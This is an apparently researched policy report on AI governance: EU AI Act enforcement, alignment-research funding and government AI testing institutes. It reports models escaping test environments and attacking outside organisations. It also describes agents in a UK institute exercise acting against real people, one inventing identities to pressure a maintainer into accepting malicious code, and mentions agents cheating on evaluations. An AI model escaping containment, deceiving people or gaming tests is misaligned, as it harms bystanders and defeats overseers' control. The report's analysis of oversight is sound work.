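Even the EU's version is less precise than the duty in the example. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it does not prescribe this test. The detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, whose signatories promise to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. A developer could therefore comply by another method, and the AI Office would have to argue that the method was inadequate.

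The Office now has the means to start that argument. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, said that information requests and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August 2026 (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). A separate regulation, in force since 10 August, sets out the procedure. It covers, among other things, the technical means of access, the choice of independent experts and the company's right to respond before a fine, according to *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a page kept by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk.

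In Britain, responsibility for an AI agent's behaviour would probably fall on the company using it, although the developer is better able to correct it. For example, the Financial Conduct Authority could ask a bank how it had tested an agent that moves customers' money. The bank could examine the agent's behaviour in its own systems, but it could not retrain the underlying model and may know little about how the developer tested it. The bank could refuse to buy without better evidence, which would put some commercial pressure on the developer.

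Japan's main sanction is publicity, and its effectiveness is hard to judge. It could hurt a domestic supplier that sells to cautious corporate customers but might have little effect on a foreign developer with few Japanese clients.

Singapore's framework has no sanctions, but it may be the easiest to follow because guidance can describe a practice in more detail than a broadly worded statute. A ministry can make the framework binding on a supplier by writing it into a purchasing contract.

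### Does a law triggered by release cover a developer's own tests?

Testing a model before release is most useful if the law also covers what goes wrong during the test. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. None of these episodes involved a sale, and the victims were bystanders.

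The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. In September, Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) described the first reported use of these powers, a set of questions to selected developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the breaches. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. On 9 October, the Commission held a special meeting of its expert panel to discuss loss-of-control incidents (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

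The European Commission could open formal proceedings in December or delay them until January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the companies' replies.

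The companies' best defence is probably Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development from the Act before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Lawyers told reporters in October that the Act therefore does not cover the incidents, since both happened during tests. There are three ways round the exemption, but none is certain to work.

Article 55 of the AI Act and the Code of Practice require developers to manage systemic risk throughout a model's lifecycle, including during development before release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) treats this requirement separately from the question of whether the Act covers models that a company only uses in-house. If a developer sells a model, the Commission can argue that the developer should also have managed its risks during testing. Bloomberg's sources seem to have meant something like this when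 they said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A critic could answer that if a later sale brought every earlier test under the Act, the exemption would protect only models that were never sold.

The EU AI Act covers an AI system once somebody puts it into service, which the Act defines to include a developer's own use in the Union. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) also interprets this definition as covering in-house systems. It is harder to show that the Act covers a model by itself, because general-purpose models are covered only when they go on the market. To address this, Pistillo relies on Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which treats a model as being on the market once its developer has built it into a system of its own and put that system into service. Most models that staff work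 with would meet this condition, because they need tools and an interface to be useful.

The same recital has an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. Because Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies, a European regulator would also need a link to the Union, such as staff in a European office who used the system or its output.

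*EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* notes that the Act's research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that attacks a real company is no longer in a laboratory. But the Act defines real-world testing as planned trials with human participants and prior approval from the authorities, so it would be odd to treat an accidental escape as an unregistered trial.

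Developers may also rely on Article 2(6), which exempts systems and models built and used solely for scientific research and development. To define "scientific", Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, which separates small-scale research under controlled conditions from research aimed at products. That standard would cover a small model made deceptive to study deception, but not a better training pipeline for the next commercial model. Pistillo admits that scale is a doubtful guide, because CERN's particle collider is enormous and plainly scientific. Purpose is not much clearer, since a discovery made for safety reasons may end up in a product.

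Pistillo concludes that internal use could bring a system under the Act unless it serves only scientific research, and that testing before any use, even internal use, arguably falls outside the Act. For each of the summer's breaches, the Commission therefore has a reasonable case if staff were already using the model for ordinary work or the company later sold it. The case looks weak if the model was still in development and never left the company. The breach that OpenAI disclosed in July is also harder to pursue because it happened before the Commission's enforcement powers began, although the duties had applied for almost a year.

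Such a gap matters more as companies keep strong models internal for longer. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. Pistillo also cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones in early 2026. Legislators can close the gap by naming internal use in the law, as California did in SB 53. EU legislators did not, so the Commission has to base its case on definitions written mainly for products.

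### Scoring a whole set of policies

A single article of law gives a poor picture of a country's approach to AI, even though it can decide a case. Britain, for example, has no AI act but looks much more active when its regulators and testing institute are counted. Prabhakar and colleagues therefore score the whole policy portfolio, meaning all the laws, guidance, budgets and institutions a government uses to act on AI.

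Evaluators first fix a cutoff date and list every document in the portfolio, so that nobody can add one later to improve a bad result. They then look for provisions that answer a long list of narrow questions, such as who must test a system and whether a responsible person can shut it down. They score each answer from 1 (no provision) to 5 (a provision that specifies the actor, the procedure and, where relevant, the enforcement), and must cite the passage that supports each score. If they cannot tell whether a provision exists, perhaps because the government has not published the document, they mark the item "not scorable" and leave it out. This is fairer than giving a country a 1 because its documents are hard to find.

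The questions belong to 25 criteria in five categories: safety, feasibility, scope, individual rights, and economic and social benefit. The total is a weighted sum, as in the indices, but each question's weight is multiplied by the weights of its criterion and category. By default, the five categories have equal weight, as do the criteria within each category and the questions within each criterion. Legal force is the fourth question under enforceability, one of six criteria in the feasibility category, so it accounts for at most 1/5 × 1/6 × 1/4 of the total, or about 0.8%. A country that moved from 2 to 5 on this question by turning voluntary guidance into binding law would gain at most 0.025 points from it on the five-point scale, though its scores on related questions, such as sanctions, might also rise. Prabhakar and colleagues advise starting with the category scores, which for alignment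 means the safety category.

Full scores have not yet been published for any country. The only worked example covers legal force, where the EU's AI Act and Korea's AI Basic Act would each score 5 and Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework would score 2. This is a fair illustration of the method, but it does not show which country has the better policy.

The framework's scores depend on documents, so a carefully drafted law that nobody enforces can score well, while an effective regulator that relies on phone calls and habit scores badly. Prabhakar and colleagues say that the steps from 1 to 5 are not necessarily equal, yet their formula averages them as if they were. They also have not shown that different evaluators would reach the same scores. They recommend that evaluators work independently and publish a measure of their agreement before discussing differences. Until somebody does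 this for complete portfolios, the framework is most useful as a checklist. A ministry could use it to find out in a few weeks that its portfolio has three documents on ethical principles and nothing about who may stop a malfunctioning system.

### What national strategies predict

Other researchers compare strategies, which governments publish far more often than AI laws. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) found 95 national strategies and coded 74 of them, along with three regional ones. They recorded each document's goals, proposed approaches and principles, and tracked how these changed over time.

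Governments agree on much at this level. Of the 74 strategies, 71 support national AI research and 68 call for ethical use of AI. They differ much more on human rights goals, public participation and principles such as diversity and inclusion. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", in which a government adopts ethical language but does little to act on it. Azin and Zandhessami's smaller study had similar findings. The near-unanimous support for research is only weakly encouraging for alignment, since a government could keep a promise to support AI research by funding better chatbots and no work on controlling them.

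Faveri and Bhasin also compared national strategies with regional ones. Members of the African Union followed their regional strategy most closely. EU countries matched their regional strategy on regulation and the economy but diverged from it on human-centred values. Results for the Nordic and Baltic countries were mixed.

In *How countries write their AI futures*, Antoine and Chalmers scored the latest AI strategies of 56 countries on eight themes, including ethics, regulation, growth, public services and climate. They then used a clustering method to group countries with similar profiles. None of the four resulting groups resembled the three camps often used in discussions of AI policy, which are an American camp that favours innovation, a European one that favours regulation and a Chinese one led by the state.

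The United States shared a group with Australia and Britain, as might be expected, but also with Bangladesh, Brazil and Ethiopia. EU members were split. France and Germany were in a group with Saudi Arabia and South Korea that stresses ethics and regulation, while Denmark, Italy and Sweden were in the American group. China was grouped with India, Japan, Singapore and Estonia. A fourth, small group consisted of countries that said little about any of the themes. It included the United Arab Emirates, which has one of the highest adoption scores in the Oxford index, so a country with a short or vague strategy can evidently still have a lot of AI activity.

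Antoine and Chalmers acknowledge that their results depend on which documents they chose. They used the 2025 action plan for the United States, and the administration's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the country elsewhere on the map. Their evidence is still good enough to reject the three camps as a guide to what governments say they want.

They go further and argue that reading the strategies is a better way to anticipate regulation. The laws give little support for this. Denmark's strategy resembles America's, but the AI Act applies in Denmark just as it does in France. Japan, India and Singapore write about AI much as China does, but China has binding rules for AI services, while the other three rely on AI-specific instruments without penalties. EU membership predicts legal duties very well because the members share a law. Two countries that aren't both in the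 EU can still treat a developer differently, even if they have similar strategies and binding laws. Germany and South Korea are in the same group, but a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train would be presumed to carry systemic risk in Germany and would fall below the threshold in Korea.

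## Public funding of alignment research

A government does not need legal power over AI developers to pay for alignment research. Germany and South Korea could fund the same project even though they regulate AI models differently. Research grants also meet less opposition than regulation because they cost developers nothing. It is harder to determine whether the research would have happened anyway and whether developers will use the results.

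### Why companies may do too little

Alignment research is partly a public good, meaning something that many people can use at once and that is hard to charge for. A published method for detecting deception in a model works as well for the tenth developer as for the first. Suppose such a method costs £3 million to develop and is worth £1 million to each of five developers. The research is worth doing because together they would gain £5 million. But a developer that paid for it alone would lose £2 million, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. A state can fund the research and publish the result.

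The £5 million also leaves out people who never bought a model. When OpenAI and Anthropic set their safety budgets, neither had to count the costs to the organisations that their models attacked during testing.

The case for public money is strongest for alignment work that would bring a developer little gain, such as theory with no foreseeable product or checks that might show the developer's own safety claims to be wrong. It does not cover work that a company has a good commercial reason to do and can pay for itself, such as stopping its coding assistant from deleting customers' files.

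According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the AI Security Institute renewed the British government's earlier warning about current methods in a letter to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. The institute found "no reliable evidence" that these methods will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. This is a reason for more research, but it doesn't settle who should fund it.

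### Would the companies do it anyway?

Companies have the most capable models, far more computing power than a university, and customers who dislike misbehaving agents. They also pay outsiders to work on alignment. Anthropic has supported more than 200 fellows since early 2025, over 65% of whom have published work from their fellowship. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* describes a similar paid programme that runs from September 2026 to February 2027. If a ministry funded the same work, it would only save the companies money.

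The best argument for public funding, even when companies already fund alignment research, is that companies choose which questions to fund. Anthropic's fellows work on some of the company's highest priorities, and OpenAI prefers empirical work for its fellowship. Both choices are reasonable, but they leave gaps. OpenAI acknowledges this and has said it wants to support conceptual approaches that researchers can pursue outside the frontier companies. Governments also need some experts whose careers do not depend on the companies they may have to criticise.

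A public funder has to avoid paying for work that would have happened anyway. Through the *AISI Challenge Fund*, which offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project, the UK government asks for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". Every applicant has a reason to claim this, so officials have to check whether it is true.

Grants do less to give researchers access to models. City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* reported that some researchers doubted how much voluntary coalitions could achieve while private companies controlled access to the most powerful systems. A university team can pay to use a commercial model, but it usually can't inspect or retrain the model without the developer's permission.

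### The Alignment Project

Britain's main fund for alignment research is the Alignment Project, which the AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 alongside its model testing. Projects must address how to contain misaligned systems or how to build aligned ones, the two questions in the Institute's research agenda. Grants run from £50,000 to £1 million, and the funders may consider larger ones. Researchers can also get computing credits and advice from the Institute's alignment team, and companies can get venture capital.

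Applicants first submitted a short proposal. Reviewers judged its relevance, feasibility, originality and practical use, and whether the team could deliver it. Shortlisted applicants then spent several weeks improving their plans with a "research sponsor" assigned by the Institute, before a separate panel assessed the full applications.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports over 800 applications for funding from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The Institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in 13 applications. The winners came from only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, which announced the awards in February 2026. By then the fund had grown from £15 million to £27 million. If all of that went to the 60 projects, the average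 grant was £450,000.

Some projects are far from any product. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on the algorithms that adjust a model during training. Current algorithms produce strong models, but researchers struggle to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. The Stanford method follows a known probability distribution, and the researchers will test whether this lets them steer training towards aligned solutions. A group including the economists Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT is studying rules and incentives for AI systems, including systems designed to forget. LawZero, a Canadian non-profit, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.

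The backers include governments, companies and philanthropies, but few of them have published the size of their contribution.

| Backer | Contribution |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | £5.6 million |
| Amazon Web Services | Up to £5 million in cloud computing credits |
| Canada, through CIFAR | C$1 million |
| Anthropic | Computing resources, no figure given |
| Microsoft | Support of unstated value |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | No figure given |

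Other backers include the British public funders UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI contributed almost half of the £12 million that the fund gained between its launch and February 2026. It is unclear from the announcements whether the £27 million includes Amazon's credits. If it does, considerably less cash is available for salaries.

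### The missing second round

In February the UK government promised a second round of Alignment Project funding for the summer of 2026, but it did not take place. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, applications are closed and the Institute is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". The Institute gives no reason for the change, but it expects to offer other academic grants.

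A lack of money probably isn't the explanation. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the Institute's testing, research and technical standards. The money could pay for more alignment grants, although the Treasury did not promise any.

The gap matters because many of the grants may have been short. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends four to six months for projects the Institute funds directly, and six to 24 months for the fund as a whole. A six-month project that started in February would have ended in August, when its team might have hoped to apply again. The Institute had also told applicants they could revise rejected proposals for future rounds. For a government that wants researchers to move into alignment from other fields, a smaller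 sum every year may work better than a large one that might not be repeated.

### How a smaller contributor takes part

Canada contributes through CIFAR, a research organisation that receives money from the Canadian, Alberta and Québec governments as well as from private donors. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes four projects that each receive C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. At about C$1.85 to the pound, C$1 million is roughly £540,000:

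£0.54 million / £27 million = 2%

Canada supports four projects with 2% of the money, and four would be nearly 7% of a portfolio of 60. It can support that many because its grants are small, at about £89,000 each for the first year, a fifth of the fund's average. The first year costs C$660,000, so the remaining C$340,000 would extend only two of the four projects for another year at the same rate.

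All four project leaders work at Canadian universities, so Canada has joined an international fund while spending its contribution at home. Its researchers also get specialised computing resources and expert support. One project leader, Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta, is studying failures too rare for ordinary tests to find. If a model fails once in a million tasks, a tester who tries 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing a failure. Better statistical methods for such cases would help every country that tests models, including those that don't contribute to the fund.

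Australia joined in February 2026 through the AI Safety Institute in its industry department. There is no published figure for its contribution, so outsiders cannot work out what it funded. Canada's approach is easier for other small contributors to copy, because a parliament can see which researchers received the money.

### Companies among the funders

Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have a commercial interest in what alignment researchers find. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the £27 million. A company is unlikely to falsify a grant holder's results, but it might prefer not to fund a proposal that could embarrass it.

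The Institute has some safeguards. It considers conflicts of interest from the first quality review onwards, and research sponsors do not sit on the panel that assesses the applications they helped to write. Researchers own the intellectual property they produce, but the Project receives a free licence to use it. According to Particle News, OpenAI has said that its contribution will not influence which projects get funding.

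The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria. Limits on publication depend on the project and the funder, and the Institute advises researchers to clarify any requirements with their funder before sharing results. Applicants who are not shortlisted receive no individual feedback, so they cannot tell whether a funder's own criteria counted against them.

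Some members of the advisory board have ties to AI companies or to a grant recipient. Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* pointed out, and Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, which won one of the grants. The Institute should therefore explain who stepped aside from which decisions. These ties don't show that anyone influenced a decision improperly, and a board without them would probably know much less about alignment.

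ARIA, one of the fund's public backers, has also faced questions about its governance. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, objected to Matt Clifford's plan to remain ARIA's chair while taking a lobbying role at Anthropic. She called it "a clear conflict of interest" and asked the government what assessment it had made. Her letter did not concern the Alignment Project, but it shows that public funding is not automatically independent of AI companies.

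The Institute could easily fix much of this by naming the funder behind each grant, publishing every funder's criteria and guaranteeing researchers the right to publish. Reducing the government's wider reliance on the same companies would be harder. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million from the Treasury and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those credits may be worth more than seven times the whole Alignment Project, and they probably give the companies more influence than a share of one research fund.

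### Fox's case for spending when regulation is blocked

In *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, Fox (2025) of the KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank, argues that governments should fund alignment research when politics prevents them from regulating. Fox wrote that the public gave AI little attention, so politicians had little to gain from safety rules, while companies had a reason to make themselves indispensable to the economy and the armed forces before voters demanded restrictions. Research funding avoids much of this conflict because it is fairly cheap and hardly anyone objects to preventing cyberattacks or engineered pandemics.

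Fox proposes a Global Alignment Fund, starting with 11 countries that had set up or promised AI safety institutes. Their combined GDP is about $60 trillion. Fox assumes that governments provide about 20% of national research spending, and would take 1% of that public share. If research spending averages 3% of GDP, the fund would receive:

$60 trillion × 3% × 20% × 1% = $3.6 billion a year

That is nine times Fox's upper estimate of world spending on alignment, $400 million a year. Fox describes the estimate as back-of-the-envelope, and it is now well over a year old, so the real increase would probably be smaller.

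The Alignment Project's first round suggests that researchers could not immediately use as much money as Fox proposes. Funding the 41 shortlisted proposals that were turned down would have cost another £18 million, at £450,000 each. Funding all 800 applications, regardless of quality, would have cost £360 million, or about $480 million. That is less than a seventh of what Fox's fund would receive every year. Larger experiments could use more money, and steady funding would attract new researchers, but training them takes years. The evidence supports doubling or tripling a fund like the Alignment Project more clearly than it supports Fox's figure.

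The political part of Fox's argument is also dated. Fox expected a "wake-up moment" within one to three years, and several events in 2026 could count as one. Burnham told a parliamentary committee in November that it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown in importance as an issue since July. The EU can now fine developers. Fox's argument may therefore apply best to countries that import their models, since they have little legal power over foreign developers even when their voters are alarmed.

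But those countries also face the main weakness of public funding, which is that developers don't have to use what the researchers discover. If a new method makes a model safer but slower, a government without authority over the developer cannot require the developer to use it, so public research is more valuable when some government has that authority. Fox suggests that countries without frontier models could receive access to models in return for joining the fund. That might help them adopt safer models, but only if the companies or their host governments agree to provide access.

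Fox also concedes that alignment may be impossible to solve, but argues that policymakers would learn something important if a major effort failed. This is a good argument if the programme is long and well funded, but if a single round of 60 grants failed, they could not tell whether the problem was unsolvable or the research was underfunded.

### Public money elsewhere

Britain has other public programmes close to alignment, including ARIA's Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams working on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system meets its specification. Canada's research programme at CIFAR supports 16 AI safety projects, including the four in the Alignment Project.

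The United States, China, Japan, Singapore and the EU are not among the Alignment Project's government backers. The White House called for similar funding a week before Britain launched the project, according to Transformer, but the project's American backers are companies and philanthropies.

Any of these governments may pay for alignment research under another name. A grant for "trustworthy AI" could support work on deceptive models or on medical privacy, and a state laboratory might fund alignment work from its general budget. To compare countries fairly, someone would have to go through the awards and count the alignment projects, whatever their titles.

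Rival governments have a reason to share the results of alignment research. A misaligned Chinese agent could attack an American server as easily as a Chinese one, so the United States would gain if Chinese developers used the research. American officials might still object to publishing it, because it might also help Chinese companies build better products. Fox hopes that alignment funding could set a precedent for cooperation between the United States and China.

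## Government institutes that test advanced models

A government that funds alignment research also needs to know how particular models behave, but most ministries employ nobody who could find out. AI safety institutes exist to fill this gap. Britain founded the first in 2023, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). In a Fortune column, *A troubling rogue AI incident*, Kahn (2026) describes it as a model for the American institute and at least ten others, from Kenya to Canada. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since followed, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

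### From access to report

An institute must first get access to a model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with enough computing power can test those models without permission. The American institute has assessed one such model, the Chinese GLM-5.2. Developers keep most of the strongest models closed, so an institute needs the developer's consent to test one before release. AISI has access agreements with the major frontier developers and has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the July annual report of DSIT (2026), the science ministry that ran AISI at the time. The American institute signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

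The depth of access matters as much as its timing. For hacking tests, developers let AISI switch off their cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests and actions. AISI wants to measure a model's full capabilities, and the filters would hide some of them.

The testers then have to turn a concern into a task they can score. To measure how much a model could help a hacker, AISI builds simulated networks called cyber ranges and tells an AI agent to find a protected piece of data inside one. An alignment evaluation measures conduct rather than this kind of capability, so the testers have to decide beforehand which actions are out of bounds. They also have to check that the task can be completed without those actions. Otherwise, they will learn only how the model behaves when no permitted solution exists.

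A model can act differently each time it attempts the same task, so testers run it repeatedly. One AISI exercise in July 2026 put seven models through 122 runs on two cyber ranges. Software then scans the transcripts, and specialists read the suspicious ones.

The result also depends on how much computing the testers can afford. If they stop an agent after an hour, it may look harmless even though it would have broken in after ten. A cheap test can therefore reveal a danger, but failing to find one is weak evidence that the model is safe. AISI warned that cheaper tests may lead policymakers to underestimate models, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

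Finally, the institute reports its findings to the developer and to its own government. The developer can fix problems before release, and Kahn notes that companies often publish AISI's findings in their models' technical reports. AISI also advises allied governments and releases many of its testing tools, including a platform called Inspect. Its directors sometimes address government leaders publicly, as in de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

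The public may learn less than these reports suggest. Wählisch (2026) points out in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that a company can cite government testing without disclosing what the testers found or whether they considered the company's response adequate. An institute could insist on publishing its own summary, though some developers might then refuse access.

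### What a finding can force

If AISI discovers two weeks before a launch that a model lies to its supervisors whenever a task goes badly, staff can tell the developer and brief ministers, but they cannot order the company to retrain the model or postpone the launch. The American institute cannot do so either, because it works through voluntary agreements. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised its own voluntary testing framework in August without publishing it. The EU's AI Office can demand access and impose fines, but it is a regulator.

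The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for release and intervene when a model causes harm. It complains that AISI has excellent technical staff but no connection to regulatory action (MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026)). The British government had rejected a similar idea in October 2025. Asked in the House of Lords whether AISI would get binding functions, a minister said that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). The government's position had softened a little by August 2026, when the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, still defended voluntary testing but would not rule out legislation (eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent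 Security Incidents*).

An advantage of the voluntary system is that a company that fears no penalty has less reason to hide an unfinished model. AISI's record suggests that many companies will agree to testing on those terms, but it doesn't show whether they will act on a bad result. Wählisch adds that an institute that criticises a developer too forcefully may lose access to the developer's next model.

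Parliament could require developers to give testers access but leave decisions about release to someone else. This would remove most of AISI's dependence on goodwill without turning its researchers into enforcement officers.

### Three designs and their price

| | United Kingdom | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Cabinet Office | Commerce Department | Two federal agencies, for now |
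| Focus | Misuse, alignment, control and other serious risks | National security and American competitiveness | Cybersecurity first, a broader remit later |
| Yearly budget | £66 million | $10 million | Undecided, with proposals from €60 million to at least €75 million |
| Access to closed models | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement |
| Power to enforce | None | None | None, but both host agencies have some |

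AISI employs more than 100 technical staff, so its budget comes to at most £660,000 for each of them. That money also pays for other things, such as policy and operations staff, but AISI has separate priority access to public computers worth over £1.5 billion, which a new institute elsewhere would probably lack. At the same ratio, the American budget of about $10 million (£7.5 million) would support 11 technical staff. This rough figure suggests that $10 million pays for one competent team, which could hardly cover hacking, biology and alignment at once.

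The United States shows that a large AI industry does not guarantee a strong institute. The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute in 2023. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and it recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found that it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. One director was hired and fired within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials said that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could alter or mute the findings, while others think that being close to the president could bring the institute more money.

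### Safety or security

Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name in February 2025, and the United States did the same in June. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains that safety means preventing general harms, including those from faulty equipment, whereas security usually involves an adversary. On an aircraft, for example, a weak wing is a safety problem and a passenger with a bomb is a security problem. Misalignment resembles the weak wing, so an institute devoted strictly to security might neglect it.

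After Britain renamed its institute, the AI Now Institute, an American research group, warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could clear systems that were not ready. AISI still studies how reliably models behave as intended and how people could keep control of partly misaligned models, so its research has not so far narrowed as its new name might imply.

The American change went further. When commerce secretary Howard Lutnick announced it, he promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The official mandate, published on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, directs staff towards "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It mentions covert, malicious behaviour only in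 connection with adversaries' systems, so it does not clearly cover an American model that misbehaves without foreign involvement. In practice, staff have some room to study such behaviour. The centre's research blog covers agents that cheat on evaluations, a plain case of specification gaming.

### Germany's unsettled institute

Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create an institute, more than two years after the government endorsed an international statement in Seoul that encouraged such bodies. The debate had gained attention partly because Germans worried that attackers might use Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, against the country's banks. CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* notes that AISI was the only government body outside the United States involved in that model's release.

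The new institute began as a "virtual" body, drawing on staff at the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA). It was at work in early August, before its formal announcement at the end of the month. On 27 October the government told parliament that it had no concrete long-term plans for the institute's organisation, staff or funding (Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026)).

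#### Scope

The council's decision seems to be mainly about cybersecurity, but the digital ministry has promised a wider remit in a second phase. The industry association Bitkom (2026) wants a narrow research body that focuses on frontier models and works with the British and American institutes. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence would add privacy, ethics, human oversight and AI in workplaces and hospitals. Much of their list is ethics policy rather than alignment policy, and Germany already has authorities for privacy and employment law. An institute that covered the whole list would have fewer people for work that nobody else in the country does.

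Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, see a more immediate problem with leaving the scope open. A developer deciding whether to share an unreleased model needs to know whether the testers are scientific partners or may later be given regulatory tasks. They also argue that the institute should be free to look beyond general-purpose models, for instance at specialised models of genetic sequences that could help someone design a pathogen. This is sensible as long as "frontier AI" doesn't come to mean every unusual model.

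#### Company form and pay

German law generally stops bodies that depend on federal funding from paying staff more than comparable federal employees. This is a serious handicap when they compete with AI companies for staff. Pralle and colleagues cite an industry estimate that pay for safety and alignment specialists has risen by 45% since 2023. AISI pays better than the rest of the British civil service. The Decoder reports that Bitkom wants Germany to copy the British model "as closely as possible", with salaries outside the public pay scales.

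One solution would be a GmbH, or limited company, owned entirely by the federal government. Germany already runs its agency for disruptive innovation, SPRIND, this way. A 2023 law lets SPRIND decide for itself to exceed the pay limit when it has compelling reasons. The law also lets it manage 30% of its yearly federal allocation more freely, including by carrying money into later years. This budget flexibility would suit an institute whose priorities can change within weeks.

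But the company form alone would achieve none of this. SPRIND has these freedoms because parliament wrote them into a statute, and Pralle and colleagues acknowledge that a public-law body might be able to get similar ones. A GmbH also wouldn't protect researchers from political pressure, because the government, as sole shareholder, would appoint the director and could issue instructions. A guaranteed right to publish would do more to protect researchers' independence.

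#### Location

The German government chose Berlin for the first phase of its institute, reportedly to keep the institute near the ministries it will advise. Saarbrücken, Munich, Dresden, Darmstadt and Bonn also had advocates, and the government has not decided where to locate the second phase. Saarland had offered to cover the rent for a time, and its economy minister says the state will try again. Regional development is a legitimate aim, but specialists who must brief ministers at short notice, sometimes with classified material, are more useful nearby.

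#### Distance from the regulator

BNetzA has enforcement powers under the AI Act, and BSI has them over information security. A developer might worry that a finding shared in confidence with the institute would reach BNetzA, which could ask the European Commission to act on it. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute might share only general findings with the two agencies, and nothing that identifies a developer.

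This would reassure companies, but it would also withhold the information that regulators need most. A general briefing on the dangers of AI won't stop the release of a model with a dangerous fault. Wählisch asks for a formal route from evaluation to action, including rules on when BSI, BNetzA or the AI Office must become involved. The government can meet both demands if it defines in advance a small class of severe findings that testers must report to regulators, and keeps the rest confidential. Developers would at least know the terms before they handed over a model.

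### When the testers cause the incident

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system. Staff then found that AI agents in a 122-run exercise had acted against real people and organisations 19 times, across 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the investigation has found no real-world harm.

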